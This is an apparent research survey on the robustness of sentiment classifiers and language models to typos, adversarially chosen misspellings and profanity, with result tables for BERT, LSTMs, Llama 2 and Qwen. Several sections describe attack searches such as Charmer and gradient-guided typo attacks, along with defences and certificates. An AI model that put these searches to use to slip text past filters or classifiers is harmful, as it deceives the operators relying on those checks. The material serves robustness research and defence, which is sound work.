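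The typo tests may also have covered only a few dozen texts, although the study lists 983 Amazon reviews and 1,101 SST sentences. The unrounded accuracy on SST after the typos is 0.6129, which no whole number of correct answers out of 1,101 gives, but 19 out of 31 does. The accuracy before the typos matches 25 out of 31, so in a test of that size the 19-point loss would come from six sentences. The Amazon figure of 0.7636 is likewise impossible with 983 reviews but matches 42 out of 55.

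Ouyang and colleagues report that ChatGPT could give different responses to the same input even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. Its behaviour also changed over time, and on the same Amazon data the December 2023 version was worse at recognising neutral reviews than the June version. Some of an LLM's answers will therefore change between two runs even if the text doesn't, so a careful invariance test should first measure how often this happens and then compare the failure rate for typos with that rate. Cho and colleagues examined this random variation in the three LLMs they tested and concluded that it wasn't a major concern.

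### What is known about newer models

These results all come from older models. BERT dates from 2018, and the ChatGPT of 2023 is several generations old. No published test appears to measure how typos affect sentiment classification in the leading models of 2026. The sentiment test that Karanam and Bhargav published in November 2026 used DistilBERT, which dates from 2019. Its failure rate of 1.5 percent is lower than any in CheckList, but with about 200 reviews the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4 percent, roughly the same as RoBERTa's.

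Cho and colleagues tested a late-2023 version of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2 on four tasks, one of which was classifying the sentiment of sentences from SST-2. Swapping characters changed 18 percent of the answers, common misspellings 20 percent and keyboard mistakes 21 percent. These can't be read as rates for sentiment, because they pool it with answering questions, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and identifying how two things in a text are related, and failure rates varied widely by task. Over all kinds of edits, the rate was 12 percent for answering questions and 32 percent for identifying relations. If the share of genuine faults among typo failures was also near 60 percent, a pooled failure rate of 20 percent would mean a genuine fault rate of about 12 percent.

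In the most recent LLM result on sentiment alone, from Tao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B lost eight points when a tenth of the characters were replaced. That is much heavier damage than one typo per sentence, which suggests that a single typo has little effect on such a model.

The remaining evidence on newer models comes from other tasks. The closest to sentiment classification is intent classification, which sorts users' requests by what they want done. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 41 open models on 500 requests, with and without typos. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on clean text, 0.718, but typos reduced its accuracy almost nine times as much as they reduced that of its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The study used a single random set of typos, so the exact ratio may not hold up. Still, such a large gap between two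 related models suggests that high accuracy on clean text doesn't guarantee robustness to typos.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. They misspelled 10, 40 or 70 percent of the words in 12 languages. None of their tasks involves sentiment. The closest is natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The Qwen models' scores on this task hardly changed with 10 percent of the words misspelled, and the OLMo models lost less than ten points even at 70 percent. On school mathematics problems, the Qwen models' scores fell from about 40 to 27 at 70 percent. A misread word early in a calculation can make every later step wrong, whereas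 choosing a label requires only a general grasp of the text. Sentiment classification should behave more like the inference task, though nobody has confirmed this for these models.

Larger models seem to lose less from typos, but not reliably. When a tenth of the words were misspelled, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9 percent of its average score and the largest lost 3.7 percent. In the Qwen family, the smallest and largest models both lost 5.7 percent, and the middle one lost more. Training the models to follow instructions raised their scores on clean text, but neither that training nor adding more worked examples to the prompt reduced the losses from typos.

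The effect of typos also depends on the language. On English text with the same share of typos, the Gemma models' average score rose by 2 percent, presumably by chance, while the Qwen models lost 5.6 percent and the OLMo models 3.0 percent. The Qwen models lost 17.5 percent on Bengali, and the OLMo models, which were trained mostly on English, lost 15.8 percent on Russian. Nearly all the sentiment experiments use English, so they probably underestimate the harm typos cause for many of the world's users.

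A single typo can do more damage in some writing systems than in others. In Japanese, people usually type the sounds of a word in Roman letters, and software converts them into Japanese characters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) gives an example in which a person types "sanak" instead of "sanka" ("participation"), and the software produces two unrelated characters and a stray "k" instead of the intended word.

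Mibayashi and Ohshima gave 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters 384 multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, common sense and Japanese culture. Average accuracy fell from 0.609 to 0.562 when they swapped keystrokes in about a tenth of the words, and to 0.542 when they replaced keystrokes with wrong ones. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, one of the strongest, fell from 0.708 to 0.643 and 0.615. Typing errors therefore still cause recent models to make mistakes, but the losses don't carry over to sentiment, because each question has one correct answer, which may depend on the misspelled word.

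### Simulated typos and real ones

Nearly all of these experiments use typos made by a program. The simplest programs pick a letter at random and change it to any other, but people's errors follow patterns. Zhao and colleagues built a program called MulTypo that imitates some of these patterns. It picks long words more often than short ones and favours letters towards the end of a word. It takes wrong letters from neighbouring keys, and it swaps two letters only if a touch typist would type them with different hands. The researchers showed people 15 sentences with MulTypo's errors and 15 with errors from a program that ignored the keyboard layout. On average, English readers judged 10.0 of the first set and 4.8 of the second to look natural. MulTypo did better in every language tested except Arabic.

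Real typos are available from Wikipedia, where editors correct one another's spelling and the site keeps every version. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) describes a collection called WikiTypo, built by searching the edit histories of 320,000 pages for corrected words. Researchers can then replace words in a test sentence with misspellings that somebody once typed. Zhao and colleagues compared this collection with the two programs on one of the Gemma models, in English, German, French and Hindi. The scores below are for the inference task and the mathematics problems:

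| Source of typos | Inference, 10% of words | Inference, 40% of words | Mathematics, 10% of words | Mathematics, 40% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that ignores the keyboard | 56.3 | 48.8 | 46.9 | 26.0 |
| Real typos from Wikipedia | 57.7 | 50.2 | 53.3 | 36.2 |
| MulTypo | 55.8 | 49.3 | 53.8 | 42.7 |

The source of the typos makes almost no difference for inference, but the crude program clearly overstates the harm for mathematics. MulTypo did the least harm of the three sources in 12 of 15 comparisons (five tasks at three levels of typos), although Zhao and colleagues conclude that its effect generally lies between the other two. MulTypo's errors may be easier to read than real ones, or the Wikipedia collection may be too harsh, since it also contains edits that replaced a word with one of a different meaning.

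Only Moradi and Samwald's study directly compares common misspellings with random edits on sentiment. Misspellings from Wikipedia's list of common errors lowered BERT's accuracy on SST to 62.0 percent, well below its accuracy with any of the random edits. One would expect the opposite, because a common misspelling is more likely to have appeared in the model's training text. The study has other odd results, so this is weak evidence that real errors are worse.

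Neither source covers reviews written on phones, though many people now write them that way. MulTypo imitates only physical keyboards. Autocorrect also turns some typos into correctly spelled wrong words, which a program that scrambles letters seldom produces. The closest equivalent is another test by Mibayashi and Ohshima, who replaced Japanese words with different words that sound the same. Average accuracy fell only from 0.609 to 0.605, presumably because the rest of the question made the meaning clear. A wrong word could matter more in a short review, especially if that word itself expresses a feeling.

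## Typos chosen to change the prediction, and defences against them

Spammers misspell words on purpose so that filters miss them but readers still understand the message, and internet users get round automatic censorship in the same way, as Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) point out in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*. These writers need only one typo that fools the program, and they can keep trying until they find it.

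Few people have a reason to fool a sentiment classifier with typos. Researchers still use sentiment as a test, partly because changing one or two letters rarely changes the feeling of a review, so a changed label is almost certainly a mistake.

### Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

Under random typos, a classifier gets credit for each misspelled text it labels correctly. Worst-case accuracy is stricter. A text counts as correct only if the classifier is right about every version of it that the rules permit:

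worst-case accuracy = (1/N) × Σ min 1[C(s′) = y]

The sum is over N texts, each with a correct label y. For each text, the minimum is over all permitted versions s′. C(s′) is the label the classifier assigns to s′, and 1[...] is one if that label is correct and zero otherwise. A single misclassified version makes the minimum zero. Replacing the minimum with an average would give the accuracy under random typos.

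A classifier can be much less accurate on typos chosen to change its answer than on random ones. Suppose a text has 100 permitted edits and each has an independent 1 percent chance of changing the answer. The chance that none of them changes it is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so an attacker who can try them all will find one that does 63 percent of the time. A classifier that labels 90 percent of clean texts correctly would then score about 89 percent with one random typo and 33 percent with one chosen by the attacker.

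Two typos in the same word often have similar effects, so real edits are not independent, and this narrows the gap. But most texts have far more than 100 permitted edits. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) allows one small edit in every word, which gives the four-word sentence "the movie was miserable" 431,842,320 possible versions.

No one can run BERT on that many versions of every review, so most studies search for a damaging version and stop when they find one or run out of attempts. A search can miss a damaging version, so the accuracy it reports, the attack accuracy, may be too high but never too low. A mathematical proof can provide a figure that errs in the other direction, called certified accuracy:

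certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ attack accuracy

### One or two edits to a film review

Pruthi and colleagues allowed four edits: swapping two neighbouring letters, dropping a letter, adding one, or replacing one with its neighbour on the keyboard. They left each word's first and last letters unchanged, because people can read words with jumbled inner letters fairly well. They did not edit very common words or words of fewer than four letters.

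For one edit, the program tried every possibility until the prediction changed. Trying every pair would have taken too long, so for two edits it kept the single edit that had lowered the classifier's confidence most and then tried every edit to the remaining words. The one-edit figures are therefore exact, while the two-edit figures are upper bounds. All the models were trained and tested on whole SST sentences with two labels. Three were LSTMs that differed in whether they read words, characters or both. These are their accuracies in percent:

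| Model | No typos | One chosen edit | Two chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM reading words | 79.2 | 58.6 | 40.2 |
| LSTM reading words and characters | 80.5 | 56.6 | 35.6 |
| LSTM reading characters | 70.3 | 32.6 | 14.0 |
| BERT (word pieces) | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |

BERT was the best of the four on clean text, but after one edit it did worse than the simple word-level model. In one printed example, "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness", changing either "beautiful" to "beuatiful" or "downbeat" to "dwnbeat" turned the prediction from positive to negative. The first change might have worked by removing a positive word. The second removed a gloomy word, which ought to make a review look more positive, so the fragments of "dwnbeat" presumably had negative associations of their own.

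Added letters did BERT the most harm. When the program could only add letters, accuracy fell to 46.2 percent, compared with 54.3 for neighbouring keys, 59.2 for dropped letters and 64.1 for swaps. In Sun and colleagues' experiments with BERT, though, extra letters were the least damaging kind of typo. The results probably differ because this program searches exhaustively and has many more additions to try. Under the rules above, "beautiful" has 6 possible swaps, 7 possible drops and about 200 possible additions, so the search is more likely to find a harmful addition even if a typical one is harmless.

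BERT's 24.6 percent accuracy after two edits means that for three quarters of the sentences, the attack program found a version that BERT got wrong. BERT may still have been right about most of the other versions. Pruthi and colleagues describe this result as no better than random guessing, but the 50 percent that a guesser scores on ordinary tests is the wrong comparison. A classifier that tossed a coin for every version of a text would almost always get at least one wrong, so its worst-case accuracy would be close to zero. A classifier that always answered "positive" would score about 50 percent however many typos the text contained, well above BERT's score, although BERT is obviously more useful.

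To check that the edits hadn't changed the sentiment, the researchers asked people to read 50 altered reviews that BERT had misclassified and 50 unaltered ones. The sentiment was clear in 48 of the altered reviews and 49 of the unaltered ones. With only 50 altered reviews, the true share with unclear sentiment could be above 10 percent, but that would explain only a small part of a 44-point drop.

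### Why models with smaller tokens did worse

Under random damage, the character-level model CANINE kept more of its score than the subword models did. Pruthi and colleagues explain the opposite result for chosen typos with a measure they call sensitivity. They take one word, make every permitted misspelling of it, and count how many different inputs reach the classifier:

sensitivity = average of (different inputs to the classifier / misspellings tried)

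A word-level model converts nearly all of the 200 or so additions to "beautiful" to UNK, so an attacker effectively has one attempt at that word. BERT receives a different sequence of tokens for almost every addition, which gives the attacker about 200 attempts. In terms of the earlier calculation, smaller tokens may lower the chance that any one edit succeeds, but they greatly increase the number of separate attempts.

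The results for the three LSTMs fit this account. After one edit, the word-level version lost 20.6 points, the combined version 23.9 and the character version 37.7. But the character version was also the weakest on clean text, so some of its loss may have come from sentences it had barely classified correctly.

Sensitivity is useful for comparing models, but it can mislead when comparing kinds of typo, because it divides by the number of misspellings tried. One system tested had a sensitivity of 39.6 percent for swaps and 19.2 percent for additions. At those rates, swaps in a nine-letter word would produce two or three different inputs, and additions would produce about 40.

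### Training on typos, or correcting them first

The simplest defence, data augmentation, adds misspelled copies of the training texts. Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT with an equal number of copies containing one random edit each. Its accuracy after one edit chosen to change the prediction was 41.0 percent, lower than the 45.8 percent without any defence. Adversarial training, which repeatedly adds misspelled texts that the current model gets wrong, raised accuracy only to 47.0 percent. Both models had learned their training examples well but failed when the typo was in a word they had not seen misspelled.

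Other results for data augmentation are mixed. Jones and colleagues added four randomly misspelled copies of each SST-2 example to the training data, which raised BERT's accuracy from 8.7 to 17.1 percent in a much harsher test that allowed a typo in every word. On IMDB reviews, Jezabek and Singh (2022) found in *MockingBERT* that training BERT on misspelled text lowered its accuracy under chosen typos from 60.6 to 53.6 percent. Random copies include only a tiny fraction of the possible misspellings, so a search can still find many that were not in the training data.

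Correcting the spelling before classifying the text worked better. Pruthi and colleagues used a small neural network that represents each word by its first letter, its last letter, and the unordered letters in between. It predicts the intended word from this representation and the rest of the sentence. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same representation, so swapping inner letters doesn't affect the prediction.

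The difficulty is what to do with words outside the recognizer's list of 10,000. The researchers tried leaving them as typed, passing them to a second recognizer with a list of about 78,000 words, and replacing them with the neutral word "a". The first two columns of figures describe the recognizer, and the others give BERT's accuracy with that recognizer in front, all in percent:

| Treatment of unknown words | Words recognized wrongly | Sensitivity | No typos | One chosen edit | Two chosen edits |
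|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave as typed | 10.2 | 30.3 | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Use the second recognizer | 6.9 | 14.7 | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Replace with "a" | 10.6 | 11.3 | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

The recognizer with the most errors gave the best protection. Replacing an unknown word with "a" loses information, but it also turns dozens of different misspellings into the same harmless word before they reach BERT. The replacement lowered accuracy on clean text by two points. With an ordinary spelling corrector, After the Deadline, BERT's accuracy was 67.0 percent after one edit.

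### Grouping words that share a typo

Jones and colleagues' method, robust encodings (RobEn), sorts the 100,000 most frequent English words into groups. It then replaces every word, misspelled or not, with the most common member of its group, without trying to recover the intended word.

The groups depend on which words could turn into the same typo. For instance, "at" and "aunt" can both become "aut", so a program that receives "aut" can't determine which word the writer meant. If both words are in the same group, it doesn't have to. Putting all such words together makes the system very stable, but the groups grow large because each word may share typos with several others. "At" and "about" end up together through a chain of intermediate words, although no single typo connects them. A second version of RobEn therefore separates some frequent words, although a few typos will then change a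 word's group.

BERT is trained and tested on the replaced words. For 66 percent of SST-2 sentences, all the permitted misspellings produce exactly the same input, and most of the others produce only a handful. The researchers could therefore run BERT on every possible input and calculate worst-case accuracy exactly, even though a sentence has about 10^97 permitted versions on average. These are the SST-2 results, in percent, with one edit allowed in every word:

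| System | No typos | Accuracy under a search | Exact worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.8 | 8.7 | too many versions to test |
| BERT with word recognizer | 89.6 | 53.2 | too many versions to test |
| BERT with RobEn | 83.1 | 82.1 | 80.7 |

With RobEn, typos barely reduce accuracy, but accuracy on clean text is 10.7 points lower than BERT's. A company whose customers make ordinary typing mistakes would probably be worse off with RobEn, because a few random typos lower BERT's accuracy by less than that. RobEn makes sense only if people are trying to fool the classifier.

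### Edits outside the rules

Both defences assume that the first and last letters stay the same. Real typists often break this rule, and attackers can too. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested attacks that ignore it. Their program, Charmer, can insert, delete or replace any character anywhere, including spaces and punctuation. It first puts a space at each position in turn to find where the classifier is most easily disturbed. It then tries every character at the 20 most promising positions, keeps the most damaging edit, and repeats the process up to ten times.

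The researchers report success rates, the share of correctly classified texts whose label the search managed to change. They began with all the rules from the earlier studies in force and then dropped one at a time. These are the success rates on SST-2, in percent:

| Rules | BERT with word recognizer | BERT with RobEn |
|---|---|---|
| All in force | 70.3 | 1.0 |
| Short words may change | 74.6 | 1.0 |
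| A word may change twice | 74.1 | 5.5 |
| Last letters may change | 93.9 | 71.7 |
| First letters may change | 98.6 | 88.9 |
| Characters other than lower-case letters allowed | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| None in force | 100 | 100 |

RobEn's guarantee still holds, but it never covered these edits. Without the rules, Charmer needed only 1.28 edits on average to defeat the word recognizer, so most of the altered reviews contained a single odd character. A changed first letter or a stray comma may make one word hard for a person to read, but it seldom hides the sentence's opinion.

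Jezabek and Singh built MockingBERT partly to handle misplaced spaces. It replaces BERT's tokenizer with a network that reads characters, predicts where each word piece ends, and produces the list of numbers that BERT would normally use for that piece. The network is trained on misspelled sentences to produce the numbers for the correct spelling. BERT doesn't need retraining.

They tested it on 500 SST-2 sentences with a search that alters up to ten words, starting with those that their training data associated most strongly with the predicted label. The search makes at most four random attempts per word, so these accuracies, in percent, are generous upper bounds on worst-case accuracy:

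| System | No typos | Chosen typos, spaces unchanged | Chosen typos, spaces may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.4 | 42.2 | 38.8 |
| BERT with RobEn | 75.8 | 72.6 | 33.8 |
| BERT with MockingBERT | 86.2 | 57.0 | 56.8 |

RobEn protects far better than MockingBERT when spaces stay in place, but it is worse than no defence when they can move. MockingBERT gives moderate protection in both cases and loses at most about half as much accuracy as RobEn on clean text. This protection comes from the misspelled training sentences. A version trained only on correct spelling did worse than plain BERT on IMDB reviews.

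Abad Rocamora and colleagues also had more success with adversarial training than Pruthi and colleagues did. During training, they used Charmer to choose one damaging edit for each text and penalized BERT when the edit shifted its prediction. The success rate of a single chosen edit fell from 64.0 to 20.3 percent, while accuracy on clean text fell from 92.4 to 87.2 percent. Together, these figures put accuracy after one chosen edit at about 33 percent without the training and 69 percent with it, in tests that did not apply the rule about first and last letters. The training did not protect against attacks that replace whole words, which still succeeded 95 percent of the time.

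### What a certificate promises

A defence that survives one search for damaging typos may fail against a better search, as the word recognizer did, so some researchers look for proofs. A certificate is a proof that no combination of up to r edits to a particular text changes the label a particular classifier gives it. The label may still be wrong, so certified accuracy counts only texts with both a correct label and a certificate.

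*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) obtains certificates by deleting words at random. The system makes thousands of copies of a review, deletes each word from each copy with probability p (for example, 0.9), and classifies what is left. It then outputs the most common label.

To see why this gives a guarantee, suppose somebody replaces r words of the review. In some copies, the deletions happen to remove all r of those words, and these copies are the same whether or not anyone tampered with the text. Their share is p^r. Only the other copies can vote differently, so the winning label's share of the vote, P, can fall by at most 1 − p^r. With two labels, it still wins if

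P − (1 − p^r) ≥ 1/2

The paper proves that the same limit applies when the edits include inserted and deleted words. With p = 0.9, certifying a prediction against one edited word requires 60 percent of the vote. Two words require 69 percent, three 77 percent and six 97 percent. No prediction can be certified against seven, even if the vote is unanimous.

On IMDB reviews, the method was 88.3 percent accurate, compared with 93.5 percent for an ordinary RoBERTa model. For the median review, the prediction was certified not to change if up to two words were altered. The average review has 231 words, and each vote uses about 23 of them. That is often enough to recognize an opinion, but the same deletion rate would leave only about two words of a typical SST sentence.

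The certificate has other drawbacks. The researchers used 1,000 copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to work out the certificate, so each review needs 5,000 runs of the model instead of the usual one. Because the copies are a random sample, the guarantee holds with 95 percent confidence rather than certainty.

A two-word certificate also guarantees that the label will stay the same under changes other than typos. It covers every misspelling of any two words, but also replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" or deleting "not". Such changes should not alter the label of a long review with many opinions, but they should alter the label of a one-line review, so a classifier with a certificate for that review is certain to get one of the two versions wrong. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that sentiment can depend on a single adjective.

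In their later paper, *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) adjust the deletion rate to the length of the text, since long texts can lose a larger share of their words and still be recognizable. On four language tasks, this increased the median number of altered texts that a certificate covers by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In a review of 231 words, with a vocabulary of about 50,000, allowing one more replaced word multiplies the number of possible texts by roughly 12 million, or seven orders of magnitude, so 30 orders of magnitude would correspond to only about four more replaced words.

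*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes "proxy certificates" that take less computation and applies them to CERT-ED's limits for inserted words. Their guarantees are marginal, meaning they hold on average over many texts rather than for each text.

### Certificates for single characters

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, certify edits to individual characters, which is closer to the problem of typos. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of inserted, deleted or replaced characters that turns one text into another. Their method, LipsLev, calculates a number G, the most that any single-character edit can change the gap between the scores of the two labels. The number of certified edits is then

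r = gap between the scores / G, rounded down

If the gap is 2.3 and G is 1, no two edits can close it. The calculation needs only one run of the model and involves no sampling, so the result is certain.

The price is a much weaker classifier. An ordinary small network trained on SST-2 characters reached 86 percent accuracy, but its G was about 450 and none of its predictions qualified for a certificate. Forcing G down to 1 during training produced these results, in percent:

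| Measure on SST-2 | No edits | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under a search (Charmer) | 69.7 | 45.3 | 26.1 |
| Exact worst-case accuracy | 69.7 | 45.2 | too many versions to test |
| Certified accuracy | 69.7 | 18.7 | 1.8 |

For one edit, the exact figure comes from testing every version of each sentence, up to 33,742 of them. Charmer found nearly all the damaging edits, while the certificate covered fewer than half of the sentences that were safe. For two edits, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.8 to 26.1 percent. The certificate's main advantage at one edit is speed, since it takes about 0.002 seconds per sentence, compared with 2.3 seconds for testing every version.

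Worst-case figures need to be read together with ordinary accuracy. In a side experiment, a network trained with a very heavy penalty on large G reached 55.7 percent certified accuracy on SST-2, the highest in the study for that dataset, but it had learned to give almost every sentence the same label.

LipsLev works only for small convolutional networks, which combine short runs of neighbouring characters. It doesn't extend to BERT or LLMs, because their tokenizers can turn one changed character into several changed tokens, and because there is no fixed limit on how much a standard attention layer can magnify a small change in its input. CERT-ED works with any model, but applying it to an LLM would multiply the already large amount of computation needed for each answer by thousands.

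### Are the attacks as successful as they look?

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, argue that published success rates for attacks are exaggerated. The usual measure counts every correctly classified text whose predicted label the attack changes. They count a success only if the classifier gets the altered text wrong, the alteration leaves the correct label unchanged, and a separate program that screens for tampered text fails to detect it.

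The researchers trained the screening program, a BERT classifier, on original texts and on versions altered by TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms. GPT-4 judged whether the correct label had changed, with an estimated error rate of 10 to 20 percent. The researchers then ran five attacks on 19 models, using 100 examples from each of two tasks. One task was sorting news by topic, and the other was MNLI, in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another.

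Under the corrected measure, TextFooler's success rate against one version of GPT-2 on MNLI fell from 94.9 to 6 percent. This is an extreme case, because the screening program had been trained on TextFooler's attacks. But the success rate of DeepWordBug, which misspells important words, also fell by 51.5 points on MNLI and 20.3 on news.

Attacks that replace words often change the correct answer. Three of the five attacks did so in about 40 percent of the MNLI examples on average, according to GPT-4. DeepWordBug, which introduces typos, did so less often. This is consistent with Pruthi and colleagues' finding that people could still recognize the sentiment of 48 out of 50 altered reviews. DeepWordBug's success rate fell largely because the screening program detected its typos, some of which were easy to notice. In Abad Rocamora and colleagues' comparison of attacks, it changed an average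 of 12 characters to make BERT misclassify a news item, and these items are only about 38 words long.

The criticism therefore shows that a system with a screening program can reject many of the texts that would mislead its classifier, but not that models process misspelled words correctly. Rejecting suspicious text may be right for a spam filter, but a company that analyses customer complaints can't simply discard the misspelled ones.

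The screening program wrongly flagged 6.6 percent of unaltered MNLI examples and 0.8 percent of unaltered news items. Those texts contain few typos, and a program that has learned to treat odd spelling as tampering would probably flag a larger share of messages typed on phones. Someone who knew about the screening could also look for typos that get past both programs. Charmer often needs only one or two edits, which should be harder to detect than DeepWordBug's twelve. Gupta and colleagues did not test Charmer or sentiment classification, so it is unknown how much their correction would reduce the success rates on film reviews.

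### Chosen typos and large language models

Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran a faster, less thorough version of Charmer on Llama 2-Chat 7B, an open LLM from 2023. They placed each SST-2 sentence inside a prompt and compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible labels. The search changed 95.5 percent of the correct answers, with an average of 2.55 edits. Against BERT, the same version succeeded every time, with an average of 1.74 edits. The LLM was slightly harder to mislead, though the researchers also restricted the search further in the Llama test to save computing time.

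Llama 2 seemed much more or less robust depending on the attack's search method. DeepWordBug changed only 50.8 percent of the model's correct answers, and TextBugger, another older attack, changed 41.9 percent, even though both made more edits per sentence than Charmer. Someone who tested the model with only those two attacks would have concluded that about half of its correct answers were safe.

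Researchers have also chosen typos to disrupt reasoning. *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (2024) describes a search that uses gradients to find the words in a question that most affect the model's answer. It tries random typing errors in those words, keeps the version that makes a chosen wrong answer most likely, and repeats. The search needs access to the model's internal calculations, which the makers of closed models don't provide.

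Llama 2 is several generations old, and newer LLMs lose little accuracy to moderate numbers of random typos. But this is weak evidence about how they handle typos chosen to change the prediction. If each edit independently had a 0.1 percent chance of changing the answer, a search through 1,000 edits would succeed 63 percent of the time. A single SST sentence can have more than 30,000 possible one-character edits.

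In practice, the number of queries an attacker can make may be the stronger limit. Jezabek and Singh found that an exhaustive search for one damaging edit in an IMDB review took an average of 1,574 queries to BERT. Their search needed only 83, but it could misspell up to 40 words of a review. Either search is practical on a researcher's own computer. A company that sells access to a classifier can limit the number of queries or return only the label, which makes it harder to identify the failed edits that came closest to working.

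## Profanity and expressive spelling

Typos are accidental and shouldn't change the sentiment of a text, but writers choose swear words and many odd spellings for their effect. "The food was goooood" is warmer than "the food was good". A classifier that gives both sentences the same score passes an invariance test, but its score doesn't reflect the added enthusiasm.

### What people use swear words for

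Holgate, Cachola and colleagues (2018), in *Why Swear?*, collected 7,800 tweets containing words from a list of vulgar terms. Seven people judged the purpose of each of the 8,524 vulgar words. One word, "ass", can serve all six purposes:

| Purpose | Share of vulgar words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis | 29.8% | "a good ass day" |
| Expressing an emotion | 24.8% | "a pain in the ass" |
| Manner of speaking | 17.0% | "save my ass" |
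| Aggression | 15.2% | "You are an ass" |
| Not vulgar, such as a name | 8.2% | "Kick Ass 2" |
| Marking group identity | 4.7% | "a group of ass kickers" |

Some swear words have a more predictable purpose than others. "Fucking" was used for emphasis 85 percent of the time, and "asshole" was aggressive 86 percent of the time. The surrounding words also help identify the purpose. A program that used them to predict it reached a macro-F1 of 67.4 out of 100, on a task where human judges agreed only moderately.

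For a companion study, *Expressively vulgar*, Cachola, Holgate and colleagues (2018) had nine people rate the sentiment of each tweet on a five-point scale. Of the 6,791 tweets with usable ratings, 57 percent were negative, 27 percent neutral and 17 percent positive.

These proportions make swearing useful evidence of negative sentiment. Suppose that half the texts in a two-label training set are positive, and that those with swear words divide as these tweets do. Only 23 percent of the texts with swear words would then be positive, which corresponds to log-odds of −1.2. With no other information about such a text, "negative" would be the right guess. A classifier goes wrong when it applies the same guess to "fucking brilliant", where the second word determines the sentiment.

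### A test with four sentences

Four sentences are enough to find out whether a classifier treats a swear word as an intensifier or as a negative word: "The film was brilliant", "The film was awful", and the same two sentences with "fucking" before the adjective. This extends a kind of test, described in *Functionality learning through specification instructions* (2023), that checks that words like "really" and "very" reinforce the sentiment of the word they modify.

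For each pair, subtract the log-odds without the swear word from the log-odds with it. This gives one shift for the praise and one for the blame, which combine into two measures:

push = (shift in praise + shift in blame) / 2

intensification = (shift in praise − shift in blame) / 2

The push is the part of the effect that goes in the same direction in both sentences. Intensification is the part that moves each sentence further in its own direction. The log-odds in this table are invented for illustration:

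| How the model treats "fucking" | Brilliant | Fucking brilliant | Awful | Fucking awful | Push | Intensification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a negative word | +2.0 | +1.2 | −2.0 | −2.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| As an intensifier | +2.0 | +2.6 | −2.0 | −2.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| As both | +2.0 | +1.9 | −2.0 | −3.1 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| As nothing | +2.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |

The model that treats the swear word as both negative and intensifying is easy to misjudge. The word lowers the log-odds of a positive label in both sentences, so someone who looked only at the direction of the shifts would conclude that the model treats it only as negative. In the positive sentence, the word's negative effect outweighs its intensifying effect.

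No label changes in the table, so a test that compares only labels would miss these differences. They matter when the praise is weaker. If "The film was good" scores +0.5, a shift of −0.8 would give "The film was fucking good" a score of −0.3 and change the label to negative.

In a linear model over single words, "fucking" adds the same amount to every sentence's score, so it can't make positive sentences more positive and negative sentences more negative. Counting word pairs helps only with pairs that occurred in the training data. Neural networks can learn to treat the word as an intensifier.

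Results from one set of four sentences may reflect a quirk of "brilliant" or "awful", so the test needs many adjectives. It should also include versions with "really", to separate the effect of swearing from the effect of emphasis in general. The test only works when the swear word modifies an opinion, not when it expresses the opinion itself, as in "that game was the shit".

### How the same test comes out for people

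Cachola and colleagues ran something close to this test on human readers. They deleted the vulgar words from the tweets and had people rate what was left. About 5 percent of the tweets no longer made sense. The others changed as follows:

| Original rating | Stronger without the word | Weaker without it | Reversed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 15.2% | 34.1% | 3.7% | 47.1% |
| Negative | 5.5% | 40.3% | 7.4% | 46.7% |

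Deleting a swear word should weaken a positive tweet if the word was an intensifier, but strengthen it if the word was negative. Negative tweets can't distinguish these explanations, because the deletion should weaken them in either case. More than twice as many positive tweets became weaker as became stronger, which supports the view that the swear words were intensifiers.

Cachola and colleagues also give the average size of each kind of change. Multiplying these sizes by the percentages shows that the swear words made positive tweets about 0.24 points more positive, on average, and negative tweets about 0.47 points more negative. The formulas above then give an intensification of 0.35 and a push of −0.11. People evidently treat swear words as both intensifiers and negative words, but mostly as intensifiers. Tweets rated neutral with the swear word are consistent with this, since slightly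 more of them became positive than negative without it.

The figure for intensification is probably too high. Ratings vary by chance, so when new people rate a tweet that the first group called positive, their ratings will tend to be closer to the middle even if the text is unchanged. Cachola and colleagues report no second ratings for unaltered tweets, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### How classifiers handle swearing

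Nobody seems to have published the four-sentence comparison for any sentiment classifier. The nearest evidence comes from Cachola and colleagues' attempt to build a better one. They trained an LSTM on 5,291 of the vulgar tweets, and its predictions differed from the human ratings by an average of 0.791 points on the five-point scale. The average error fell to 0.761 when they inserted a marker after every vulgar word, and to 0.759 when they gave the model a count of the vulgar words. They conclude that explicit information about vulgarity improves sentiment analysis.

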